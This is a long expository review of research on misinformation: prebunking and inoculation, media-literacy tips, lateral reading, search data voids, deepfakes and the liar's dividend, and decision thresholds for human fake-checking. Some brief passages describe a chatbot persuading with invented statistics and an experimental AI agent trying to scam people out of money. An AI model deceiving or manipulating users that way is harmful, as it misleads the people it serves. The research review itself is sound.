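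People can give better answers in a survey without changing what they do online. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) showed ads to Twitter (now X) users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation. Some saw a 30-second video on emotional manipulation, and others saw a video about how children learn. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. In their first experiment, about 0.47% of the links each group posted led to unreliable sites.

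The failure is weak evidence about inoculation, because only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw an advertisement. Twitter's privacy rules kept the researchers from knowing which users had seen it, so any effect would have appeared in the data at less than a thirteenth of its real size. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a field study's results can depend on the period analyzed. When the researchers compared the groups over periods from one hour to several days, they found statistically significant effects that sometimes pointed in opposite directions, so a less careful team could have picked the period that favored the video.

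### How long the effect lasts

Most experiments can't show whether inoculation lasts because they test people immediately afterward, as did 35 of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. Results from later tests vary widely. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research in which the effect of their emotional manipulation video had faded within 48 hours, even on the simple task of recognizing the technique.

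The Instagram result seemed to last five months. When van der Linden's team repeated the poll in July 2025, 66.4% of the treatment group and 44.0% of the control group answered correctly, a difference of 22 points. The answers probably came from different people than in the first poll, so we can't tell whether any individual remembered the lesson that long. This time the treatment group also gave far fewer answers than the control group (244 compared with 432), and van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that more motivated viewers may have been more likely to reply.

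They also suggest one reason the effect might really have lasted. Earlier research found that how well people remember the lesson is one of the best predictors of how long inoculation works, and one technique is easier to remember than six. In that research, the effects of short lessons on one technique lasted longer than those of broader lessons. A campaign therefore has to choose between teaching one technique that people remember and several that they soon forget, unless it repeats the lesson.

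The supplement to the 30-experiment preprint suggests that the benefit of inoculation fades. Inoculated people's advantage in d′ over control groups was about 0.22 smaller four weeks after the training than immediately afterwards. Few of the pooled experiments tested people that late, so the drop could be due to differences between those experiments and the rest as much as to forgetting.

### When AI writes the message

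*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested whether people can be inoculated against AI as a source. In its two experiments, with 1,223 participants, people read a misleading AI-generated article. The article influenced their reasoning regardless of whether they were told that a human or an AI had written it. Inoculation lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but neither inoculation nor a disclaimer significantly reduced the article's influence. Correcting the false information afterwards reduced that influence, but only inoculation and correction together eliminated it.

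The inoculation changed people's opinions of AI but not how they responded to the article's claims. Outside an experiment, readers often won't know that AI wrote an article, so they won't know to apply what they were taught about AI.

Inoculation against deepfakes has a similar difficulty. Showing people the flaws in current fakes is detection training, which goes out of date when the generators change. Warning people that convincing fakes exist doesn't help them tell which videos are fake, and may mostly make them doubt real ones. Describing a particular fake before it spreads is more promising, because viewers can reject the fake's claim without inspecting the video. Ireland's electoral authorities, for example, could have told voters in advance that any video announcing a cancelled vote would be false. But this inoculates people against only a single claim, which someone has to guess beforehand.

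Technique training doesn't require readers to know whether AI wrote a message, but it works only if false messages use the techniques. Suppose that 60% of false posts and 20% of true ones use emotional manipulation. A reader who recognizes the technique perfectly and rejects every post that uses it will catch 60% of the false posts and wrongly reject 20% of the true ones, for a d′ of 1.09. If the people spreading falsehoods then have a language model rewrite their posts in a calm, factual tone, so that only 25% of false posts still use the technique, d′ falls to 0.17. The reader still recognizes manipulation perfectly, but this barely helps the reader tell false posts from true ones.

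Liars could always write calmly, but it took skill, and now a model can do it for them on request. Many people who use AI to deceive will still prefer outrage because it spreads, so training people to recognize manipulation techniques should still help against them.

Inoculation is likely to help least against a chatbot that persuades by making many specific factual claims. Someone who asks about immigration might get fifteen statistics in reply, three of them invented, without any scapegoating, false dilemma or personal attack. A well-trained viewer could correctly conclude that the answer uses none of the five manipulation techniques taught in the videos, but would still have to check the claims to find the invented figures. A video could teach people to be wary of answers that contain many statistics, but honest experts use a lot of statistics too.

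Researchers don't yet seem to have inoculated people against a technique and then had a chatbot try to persuade them. Some recent work instead uses AI to deliver the prebunking. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), for instance, gave US voters AI-generated prebunking about election misinformation as articles or chatbot conversations. The closest trial of a defense against AI persuasion is reported in *Train Yourself as an LLM* by Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), who describe it as one of the first of its kind. They gave 274 US adults either a video about the history of AI or a game in which the player acts as a language model in training, predicting words, imitating sample answers and picking the responses that earn the most reward. As in *Bad News*, players also produce persuasive messages, here about losing weight.

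Each participant then dealt with one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money out of people by any means and for no stated cause, and the third recommended hotels, some of which it listed as "Featured". People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If half the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The interval around the estimate is wide, from 4% to 65% lower odds.

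A fall in persuasion is an improvement only if people resist the right requests. Players were less likely to go along with each of the three agents, including the one collecting for charity, which is what we would expect if the game had only made them warier. Among those who did pay, players gave the charity more than the control group did ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and gave the scammer less ($43.18 compared with $60.82). This suggests some ability to tell the two apart, but the amounts come only from people the agents had persuaded, and each combination of training and agent started with only about 45 participants. To measure judgment, a trial would need enough people to show whether the game reduces payments to scammers more than it reduces gifts to charity.

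## Media literacy and checking claims against other sources

People judge the truth of news much better than they judge its origin, at least when a researcher asks them to. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled experiments in which 194,438 people rated the accuracy of true and false stories. On average, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations above false news, a large effect for psychology. Their bias toward doubting true stories was much smaller, at 0.32 standard deviations, and most of this doubt fell on news that favored the other political side. People were more skeptical of such news whether it was true or false, but they told true from false about equally well whichever side a story favored.

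These results may overstate how well people tell true news from false. Nearly all the false stories came from fact-checking websites, so somebody had already found enough evidence to refute them, and some participants may have seen the refutation. Pfänder and Altay note that in three of the papers, researchers instead collected headlines as outlets published them, and either the researchers or fact checkers rated them soon afterwards. Those studies are closer to the situation of someone who sees a new falsehood on the day it appears. Their 10,170 American participants were worse at telling true from false, and they leaned toward belief.

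Also, only two of the 67 papers used AI-generated false headlines. Loth and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their experiment, in which people judged both the origin and the truth of the same news fragments. The table shows how often participants were right about the AI-written fragments.

| AI-written text | Right about origin | Right about truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 44.6% | 65.8% |
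| False | 58.6% | 75.1% |

Machines wrote all of these fragments, yet participants answered "machine" more often when the content was false. They may have taken implausible content as a sign of AI, so that their judgment of truth shaped their judgment of origin. Another possible explanation is that language models write more oddly when told to make something up.

The experiment can't show whether people judge truth less well in AI text than in human text, because at least 2,355 of the 2,438 judgments concerned AI text. None of the models was newer than GPT-4o. Participants judged truth correctly 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% of the time when they answered faster, but careful people may be slower. Participants' accuracy on false news also fell from 71.2% over the first ten fragments to 60.9% over the 21st to 30th. Loth's team call both comparisons exploratory,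 because neither accounts for differences between participants or for people dropping out.

### Looking for warning signs in the item

Some media literacy lessons teach people to inspect an item for warning signs, such as a sensational headline, an odd layout or spelling mistakes. Others teach them to check what other sources say about the claim or its publisher.

The best-known lesson in inspection is a list of ten tips for spotting false news that Facebook showed to users in 14 countries in 2017. One tip is to be skeptical of headlines that make shocking claims. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested the tips on a representative sample of Americans. The share of false headlines that people rated as accurate fell from 32% to 24%, and the share of mainstream headlines fell from 57% to 55%.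 If a hit means rejecting a false headline, d′ rose from about 0.64 to 0.83, so the tips made people slightly better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones. The tips also made people more suspicious, as c moved from −0.15 to −0.29.

About a third of the improvement remained three weeks later. A shorter list had a weaker effect on well-educated Indians surveyed online, and that effect had disappeared by the second survey. The shorter list had no measurable effect on people interviewed in person in a largely rural part of northern India.

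Even with the effects found in the United States, the tips prevent more mistakes than they cause only when more than about one headline in five is false, assuming that believing a false headline is as bad as doubting a true one. Most people's news contains far less false information than that.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested similar tips, along with fact checks and news reports about misinformation, on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The title describes the interventions as a group better than it describes the standard tips, which in the United States didn't significantly increase doubt about true statements. There, they lowered the perceived accuracy of false statements by 0.14 points on a four-point scale, close to the 0.20 that Guess and colleagues found. Tips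 about spotting political bias increased doubt about true statements in the United States and Poland and didn't significantly reduce belief in false ones.

Neither set of tips improved people's ability to tell true from false in either country, though participants rated only three true and two false statements, so the test could easily have missed a small improvement. In the American experiment, fact checks of specific claims did improve this ability, and they reduced belief in false statements by more than twice as much as the tips did. All the American effects had disappeared a week later.

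*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that extra skepticism may partly come from test design, such as using more false items than true ones. That imbalance can't explain the result in Hoes's experiments, where true statements outnumbered false ones.

Lessons about AI can have the same side effect. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin and Pantazi report on videos that showed how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. Viewers called more news false but got no better at telling true from false. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) had more success with tips for recognizing AI-generated images, but such tips go out of date as the generators improve.

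Fluent AI text makes inspecting a source less reliable because most of the warning signs were signs of low effort. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, asked 87 American college students whether a website that disputed climate science was a trustworthy source. Before any training, 23 of them relied on the .org address or another feature of the URL, 21 on the presence of links, 14 on the design and 14 on the About page. The site's owner controls all of these. Making them look respectable used to take some money or skill, but a language model can now write the articles, the references and a sober About page in a few minutes.

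Readers can still notice that a claim is implausible. Language models spell as well in false articles as in true ones, so the participants in Loth's experiment probably compared the text with what they already knew. This works for a story about a familiar politician but much less well for one about an unfamiliar drug.

### Leaving the page

Breakstone and colleagues describe earlier research on how professional fact checkers, history professors and students at an elite university evaluated unfamiliar websites. The professors and students mostly read from top to bottom. The fact checkers left each site almost immediately to find out who was behind it, a practice called lateral reading, and they reached more accurate conclusions in less time.

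Breakstone's team taught 87 students to check claims against other sources, using four one-hour modules in an online nutrition course. Before the course, only 3 students left a climate site to consult another source, while 67 did so afterwards when they evaluated a similar site. One student who had complained about the number of colors on the home page before the course found on Wikipedia afterwards that Exxon had funded the group behind the site. But only 36 of the 67 correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 still trusted it or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

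Average scores on the whole test rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The study had no control group. Both climate sites were untrustworthy, so that task couldn't show whether students would also have rejected a good site. However, the researchers read the students' reasons, so general suspicion would not have been enough to earn credit.

A larger trial, reported in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), did have a control group. It compared 271 high school students who took six lessons with 228 who had their usual government classes. The trained students improved significantly more. According to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, their scores doubled but still reached only half the available points.

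*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* directly compares the two kinds of lesson in an experiment with 1,336 people. Those who learned to look for cues in the content became more skeptical of both true and false news. Those who learned to consult outside sources, such as by lateral reading or reverse image search, trusted true news more and false news less. That result fits an improvement in judgment, because a change in general suspicion would have shifted trust in true and false news in the same direction.

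*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports smaller effects in a nationally representative trial of 2,666 German adults. One group learned lateral reading to assess news outlets, and another learned to search for evidence about claims. Both improved slightly, though the researchers could not distinguish every effect from zero. Two weeks later, all the groups had improved, including the control group, and the trained groups no longer had a clear lead. People in both trained groups also seemed to search for more information. Lateral reading mainly reduced trust in bad sources, while searching for evidence about claims increased trust in good ones.

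The effects of classroom lessons don't always last either. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* found that literacy lessons in subjects such as history and psychology had no long-term effect on how students rated true or false news. The high school trial had students practise evaluating websites repeatedly over three months, then tested them on that skill. Adults who take one short lesson have less reason to remember it, and many will not bother to check other sources when nobody is testing them.

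### What a search brings back

Leaving the page helps only if better information is available elsewhere. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, with or without encouragement to search online first. Six professional fact checkers determined the correct answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true.

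| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, with tracked searches | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The increases for true articles in the second and fourth experiments were not statistically significant. Overall, searching made people more inclined to believe what they had read, whether or not it was true, while the literacy tips had the opposite effect. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed their answer to "false".

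In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Searches about false articles brought up at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose clearly among people for whom at least a tenth of the results were unreliable. It did not rise among those who saw only very reliable sites, but it didn't fall either, perhaps because those sites had never covered the story. (People's own choice of search terms affected which results they saw, so this comparison doesn't prove that the bad results caused the belief.)

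The search terms were part of the problem. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those with both words did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so a search for it mostly finds sites that do. Researchers call this lack of reliable results a *data void*.

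People can avoid that mistake by describing the event in their own words. Lateral reading also differs from pasting in the headline because the reader is checking who the publisher is, not who agrees with the headline. The German trial found no sign that teaching people to search had backfired. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching online, perhaps because reliable information about the pandemic was easy to find. A larger study by Aslett and colleagues, which also tested true articles, found the reverse for articles about COVID-19, so the subject alone can't explain the difference.

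Aslett's team ran their experiments before ChatGPT existed. One person with a language model can now write all the articles needed to fill a data void, which used to take a network of sympathetic websites.

### Five pages with one origin

Suppose a reader sees a post claiming that their town's hospital will close its maternity ward in March, and thinks there is a 20% chance that this is true. The reader searches and finds five pages that agree without sharing any sentences: a local news site, a parenting blog, a health newsletter, a collection of regional headlines and an answer on a question-and-answer site.

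Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a story is true, and a reporter who looks into it independently is three times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. Each independent report then triples the odds, so five of them raise the odds to 243 to 4, a probability of 98%. If only one of the five reports is independent and the other four are rewrites of that reporter's story, the odds triple only once, to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

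Now suppose the first page came from a site whose owner has a language model invent local news to attract advertising. The owner would have published the story whether or not it was true, so the five pages are no evidence for it. The probability that the story is true is still 20%, but a reader who counts each page as separate evidence will be almost certain of it.

Low-quality outlets were already reusing one another's stories when Aslett's team ran their experiments. But direct copying leaves traces, such as identical sentences, and a reader who notices them knows to count the copies as one source. A language model can remove those traces by rewriting the same article in five styles. People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) reviewed 182 studies of this tendency in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for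 an illusory truth effect*. By the fifth page, the report of the closure may seem truer because it is familiar.

Asking an AI assistant may not help, because an assistant that searches the web could find the same five pages and condense them into one confident answer, making their common origin even harder to notice. A second assistant that reads those pages adds no independent evidence. Assistants are more useful for finding where a story first appeared, if the reader then opens the source and checks it.

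The reader needs a source that would know about a closure, such as the hospital, the health authority or the midwives' union. A real closure would probably also leave other evidence, such as board minutes or letters to patients. One call to the hospital is more useful than another fifty pages that nobody can trace to a source. The reader should find the phone number independently, because whoever invented the story could also have invented a spokesperson.

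It doesn't matter here whether AI wrote the pages. A parenting blogger adds a source by calling the hospital, even if a chatbot writes up the answer, but not by retyping the rumor by hand. Established newspapers are usually a good place to look because their reporters make such calls and mistakes can damage their reputations. They still sometimes get a story wrong, so a pregnant reader deciding where to give birth should also ask the hospital.

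## What recordings still prove, and the cost of general suspicion

A reader who doubts a story about a maternity ward can call the hospital, but some claims are much harder to check. If a clip appears to show a candidate taking a bribe in a hotel room, the candidate will deny it whether or not it happened, and the recording may be the only other evidence. People have long settled such disputes by playing the recording. Philosophers disagree about how far people can still do this when fakes are cheap to make.

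### How fakes weaken genuine footage

Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains the argument using Fallis's comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have nearly the same coloring. The coloring is evidence of venom only to the extent that venomous snakes are more likely to have it than harmless ones, so it becomes weaker evidence as more harmless snakes share it. Similarly, a video is evidence of an event only to the extent that such a video is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Deepfakes make such a video more likely to exist when the event didn't happen, so even a genuine video is now weaker evidence.

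Suppose there are 10,000 allegations like the one about the hotel room, and 1% of them are true. If a bribe took place, there is a 90% chance that footage of it exists. The table shows what happens as fake footage of innocent people becomes more common.

| Chance of footage if there was no bribe | True allegations with footage | False allegations with footage | Chance that a bribe shown on video took place |
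|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The viewer's ability to spot fakes is the same in every row, and improving it wouldn't help much. If a viewer could recognize half the fakes in the last row without rejecting any genuine footage, the chance that a video they accepted showed a real bribe would still be only 15%. Getting back to 90% would require catching 99% of the fakes.

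Footage of an unsurprising event is much more likely to be real. If an event was as likely as not before anyone saw the video, a 10% chance of fake footage still leaves a 90% chance that it happened. People also have less reason to fake dull events. Harris points out that fakes threaten what we can learn from a video of a politician using a slur more than from one of the same politician uttering a platitude.

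The main difficulty with Fallis's argument is deciding which fakes count. Most deepfakes are pornographic, and Harris doubts that these weaken the evidence of a filmed speech. Fakes that fool nobody don't weaken it either. But it is hard to say whether the relevant fakes are those of this candidate, of bribes, or of politicians in general. Harris also argues that counting existing fakes is a mistake. Suppose a candidate's opponents were about to fake a video and dropped the plan only because a genuine one turned up. No fake exists, but viewers could easily have fallen for one. Yet the ability to make fakes can't destroy knowledge by itself, because people have always been able to lie and we still learn from what they tell us. Harris concludes that the relevant measure is how prone an environment is to contain fakes. That is a sensible reading of the 10% in the table, but nobody can look up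 the figure for a particular video.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) replies to Fallis with a different model of animal signals, and argues that deepfakes may produce more false positives while posing a negligible threat. A signal can indeed be useful even when it is usually wrong. A hawk that could die from one bite should avoid every snake with a coral snake's bands, even if nine in ten are harmless. An editor who sees the bribery video in the last row should put a reporter on the story, because the chance of a bribe has risen from 1% to 8%. But no jury should convict anyone on that video alone, although in the first row it might have been almost enough to convict.

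### Recordings as a check on liars

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, worries more about how deepfakes will affect ordinary honesty. We learn most of what we know from other people, and we can reasonably trust them partly because liars risk their reputations. Recordings increase that risk. Richard Nixon denied involvement in the Watergate cover-up for months, but he resigned within weeks after a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry.

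Rini thinks recordings do even more good when nobody plays them, because people who know a recording may exist have a reason to tell the truth. In 2017 Donald Trump fired the FBI director, James Comey, and hinted at tapes of their conversations that would contradict Comey's account. No tapes appeared, and many observers took this as support for Comey, who had good reason to expect that a president might record visitors.

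Recordings can work as this kind of backstop only if they have more authority than somebody's word. Rini compares photographs with paintings. A painter can move a temple to improve the view, so a painting is only as reliable as the painter, while a photograph seems to let us see the temple for ourselves. Repeated public disputes over whether recordings are real could leave them with no more authority than paintings, even if nobody believed a single fake. Public figures could then dismiss any recording, and would have less reason to be honest.

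The obvious objection is that people have edited photographs for decades without any such collapse. Rini's best reply is that video has sustained trust in photographs, because people ask to see the footage when a picture looks suspicious. They have nothing comparable for checking video.

Rini also points out that extra recordings used to settle doubts. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had captured it. Reporters found two videos shot from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight. In the last row of the table, a second independent recording would raise the chance of a bribe from 8% to 45%, and a third would raise it to 88%. But if a forger can make three matching clips as easily as one, three clips are only slightly stronger evidence than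 one.

Experiments give mixed support to the claim that video has special authority. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found deepfakes about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. But in Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), fake scandal videos substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Perhaps video affects people's feelings about a person more than their beliefs about what happened.

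Rini's prediction about honesty has less support. Rini calls the consequences speculative, and suggested in 2020 that we might have little reason to trust strangers "within a few years". Fakes have since become far more convincing, but people still take strangers' word for things every day. However, a slow decline in honesty would be hard to notice, and Rini proposes no way to measure one.

### Trust in the people behind the footage

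Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, denies that recordings ever let us see for ourselves in the way Rini describes. Someone who watches news footage relies on a profession that treats faking as misconduct, just as someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it. Habgood-Coote borrows this point from the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who argued that digital editing didn't destroy trust in news photographs because newsrooms punish people who manipulate them.

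The history of photography supports this view. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Communards onto pictures of actors and sold the results, with names and dates, as photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune. Some footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 showed toy boats. After the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked in 1869, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Newspapers routinely retouched pictures in the late 19th century. The papers became more reliable when journalists started to treat "faker" as an insult, even though faking a picture was no harder than before.

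Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes lower the reliability of recordings only by degree, as earlier fakes did. According to Habgood-Coote, an earlier paper by Harris, from 2021, also argued that viewers can rank sources of video by reliability. The table shows why this helps. A broadcaster that checks footage before showing it may keep its own rate of fakes near 0.1% while the rate among anonymous accounts reaches 10%. The same bribery video would then be 90% convincing on the news and 8% convincing in an anonymous post. (It also shows that a change "by degree" can be enormous.)

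Habgood-Coote acknowledges that Rini could accept all this and still claim to have been right. If a video is only as trustworthy as its source, it can't settle a dispute about whether the source is honest. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment, and he denied it. She then released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, but the public believed the recording and he soon resigned. If people had trusted the recording only as much as they trusted the reporter, it wouldn't have made her accusation any more credible.

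The strongest objection to relying on sources is that it most harms people whose word already counts for little. Rini mentions the smartphone videos that forced a disbelieving American public to accept that police had brutalized Black people. A bystander who films such a video has no newsroom to vouch for it. Professional norms also deter only people who have a profession to lose, so they don't deter anonymous forgers.

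Everyday disputes have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 lay people to judge real and AI-generated photographs like those customers send to support a claim, such as pictures of spoiled food or a dented car. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only about half the time on images from the two strongest generators. Tan and colleagues also describe reports of customers who seem to have gotten refunds with AI-altered pictures of damaged goods. A refund clerk usually has only the picture and the customer's story. The clerk can ask for the item back, but that costs more than looking at a photograph, and for a cheap item it may cost more than the refund.

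### What warnings about deepfakes do

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested the effects of warning people about deepfakes in two experiments. In the first, an actor played a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About 1,400 people watched either the real video or a deepfake of the same speech. Half of them saw a warning above the video that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

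Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake, from −0.4 to +0.1, and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the warning made people more suspicious without making them any better at telling real from fake.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew Romney's party, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who agreed that it was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. By leading more people to mistake the clip for a fake, it also lowered by 14.1 percentage points the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

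The warning had little chance to help in these experiments. The real and fake versions of the essential oils speech had the same words and setting, so participants could judge only by the image, and they couldn't look the politician up. The warning also appeared directly above the video, while in ordinary life people may hear about deepfakes days before they see a suspicious clip. Ternovski and colleagues limit their conclusion to alarming messages of this kind and suggest that other lessons could work better. Still, a general warning is the easiest thing for a news program or a government to offer. Hoes and colleagues found that tips about political bias made people doubt true statements, and general warnings seem to have the same side effect.

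### The liar's dividend

As people learn that convincing deepfakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly call it fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit to guilty people the *liar's dividend*.

A denial should carry little weight by itself, because guilty and innocent people would both make one. It becomes more plausible when more of the people who make it are innocent. Suppose everyone with footage against them in the bribery example calls it fake. When the chance of fake footage is 0.1%, nine in ten of them are lying. When it is 10%, only one in twelve is lying, so a guilty person's denial is more believable too.

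The tactic seems to work better against text than against video. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of real political scandals and then the politician's response. When people had read about the scandal, falsely calling the story misinformation won politicians more support than apologizing or staying silent. Such claims were largely ineffective against video, which fits Rini's view that video has had more authority than a written report. But the experiments predate today's video generators, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

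People can also doubt genuine footage when no one is lying about it. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public since a stroke months earlier, gave a speech on video that some opponents called a deepfake. Rini considers it unlikely that the video was fake, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. Ternovski and colleagues recount that forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video, and that the officer who made the arrest said he had relied on his "naked eye".

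Suspicion is also selective. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* points out that uncertainty about video can leave people freer to believe what suits them. Barari and colleagues found evidence of this in their participants, who often mistook authentic scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician belonged to their own party. General suspicion therefore gives partisans an excuse to ignore evidence against their own side, while they may go on believing evidence against the other.

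### Human authors under suspicion

Writers and artists face a similar problem, because their audiences now suspect that AI did the work. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 35.1% (13 of 37) of the reviews of books about generative AI and 5.7% of the reviews of gardening books. Some reviewers cited good evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing.

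Dibia's data can't show how many of these suspicions were wrong, but r/RealOrAI users and the ordinary readers in Russell's experiment often mistook human work for AI. Even a low error rate produces many false suspicions when a book is popular. If 2,000 people read a typical human-written book and had the same 3% false-alarm rate as Russell's expert readers, about 60 would suspect AI, and an angry review from one of them could start a rumor.

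An accusation of using AI can hurt an author even if the work is good. Dibia cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower when they were labeled AI-generated. The accusation is also hard to disprove. *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026) describes the argument over *Daggermouth*, a viral romance by H. M. Wolfe, after an analysis attributed 60% of it to AI. An author accused in this way can show drafts and notes, but a language model can produce those too.

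Most of this suspicion is unnecessary. A gardener who finds a book shallow can say so without guessing who wrote it, and other buyers will learn more from an example of its bad advice about roses than from a theory about the author.

### Fakes that do damage without convincing anyone

A fake can also harm its subject even when viewers know it is fake. In 2018 a user of a deepfake forum asked for a fake gay video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya. Rini quotes the request: "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done."

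Michael Hameleers and colleagues tested a milder version of this idea in 2021, as Petrova (2026) describes in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. They showed genuine or manipulated political videos to more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. One deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seem to sympathize with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. The other made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, appear to give a speech against immigrants.

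Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinion of both politicians still fell, especially among people who had supported them. Fact checks made participants even less likely to believe the deepfakes but didn't restore the politicians' reputations, and media literacy warnings had almost no effect. In the United States, a second viewing hurt the politician's reputation further without making the deepfake more believable.

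The headline goes a little further than the results. Participants suspected the videos were fake but didn't know it. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that Pelosi praised the rioters has some reason to think slightly less of her. That explanation doesn't fit the fact checks very well, though, because they reduced belief and so should have reduced the harm. The damage had also largely faded by the end of the week, but a campaign could still benefit from a fake that works for only three days if it released the video shortly before the vote.

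Dan's experiment, with 2,085 participants, had a more hopeful result. Journalists' fact checks substantially reduced the harm from fake scandal videos, and in some cases removed it. The two studies used different politicians and accusations, which may explain why their results differ. A fact check can show that an alleged bribe never took place, but the memory of Pelosi's face and voice defending a riot may be harder to erase.

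Pornographic deepfakes are the clearest case of harm that doesn't depend on deception. According to Rini, they made up 96% of the roughly 15,000 deepfakes that the security firm Deeptrace found online in 2019. Viewers often know that the actress in the video never made it, and may have looked for it for that reason. She is humiliated even if every viewer knows the video is fake, so labeling it does little for her. She needs the site to take it down.

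## When a human check stops being worth having

The value of having a person look for fakes depends on how often the person is right and on what somebody will do with the verdict. An 8% chance that a bribery video is real, for example, can justify an investigation but not a conviction. Similarly, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to change how doctors manage the patient.

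### The rule

Suppose a news website publishes videos that readers send in, and an editor watches each one for signs that it is fake. Rejecting a genuine video costs the site an amount *a*, and publishing a fake costs it *b*. If *p* is the probability that a video is fake, rejecting it costs (1 − p)a on average and publishing it costs pb. The site should therefore reject the video when

p > a / (a + b)

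If publishing a fake is 19 times as bad as losing a genuine video, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Pauker and Kassirer derived the same rule in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. With b for B and a for H, the two formulas are identical.

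The probability p that a video is AI-generated rises when the editor flags it and falls when the editor passes it. The site should reject a video if p is above the threshold, so the editor's verdict is useful only if a flag would put p above the threshold and a pass would put it below. If p would be below the threshold even after a flag, the site should publish every video, and if p would be above it even after a pass, the site should reject every video, so in both cases the editor doesn't need to watch them.

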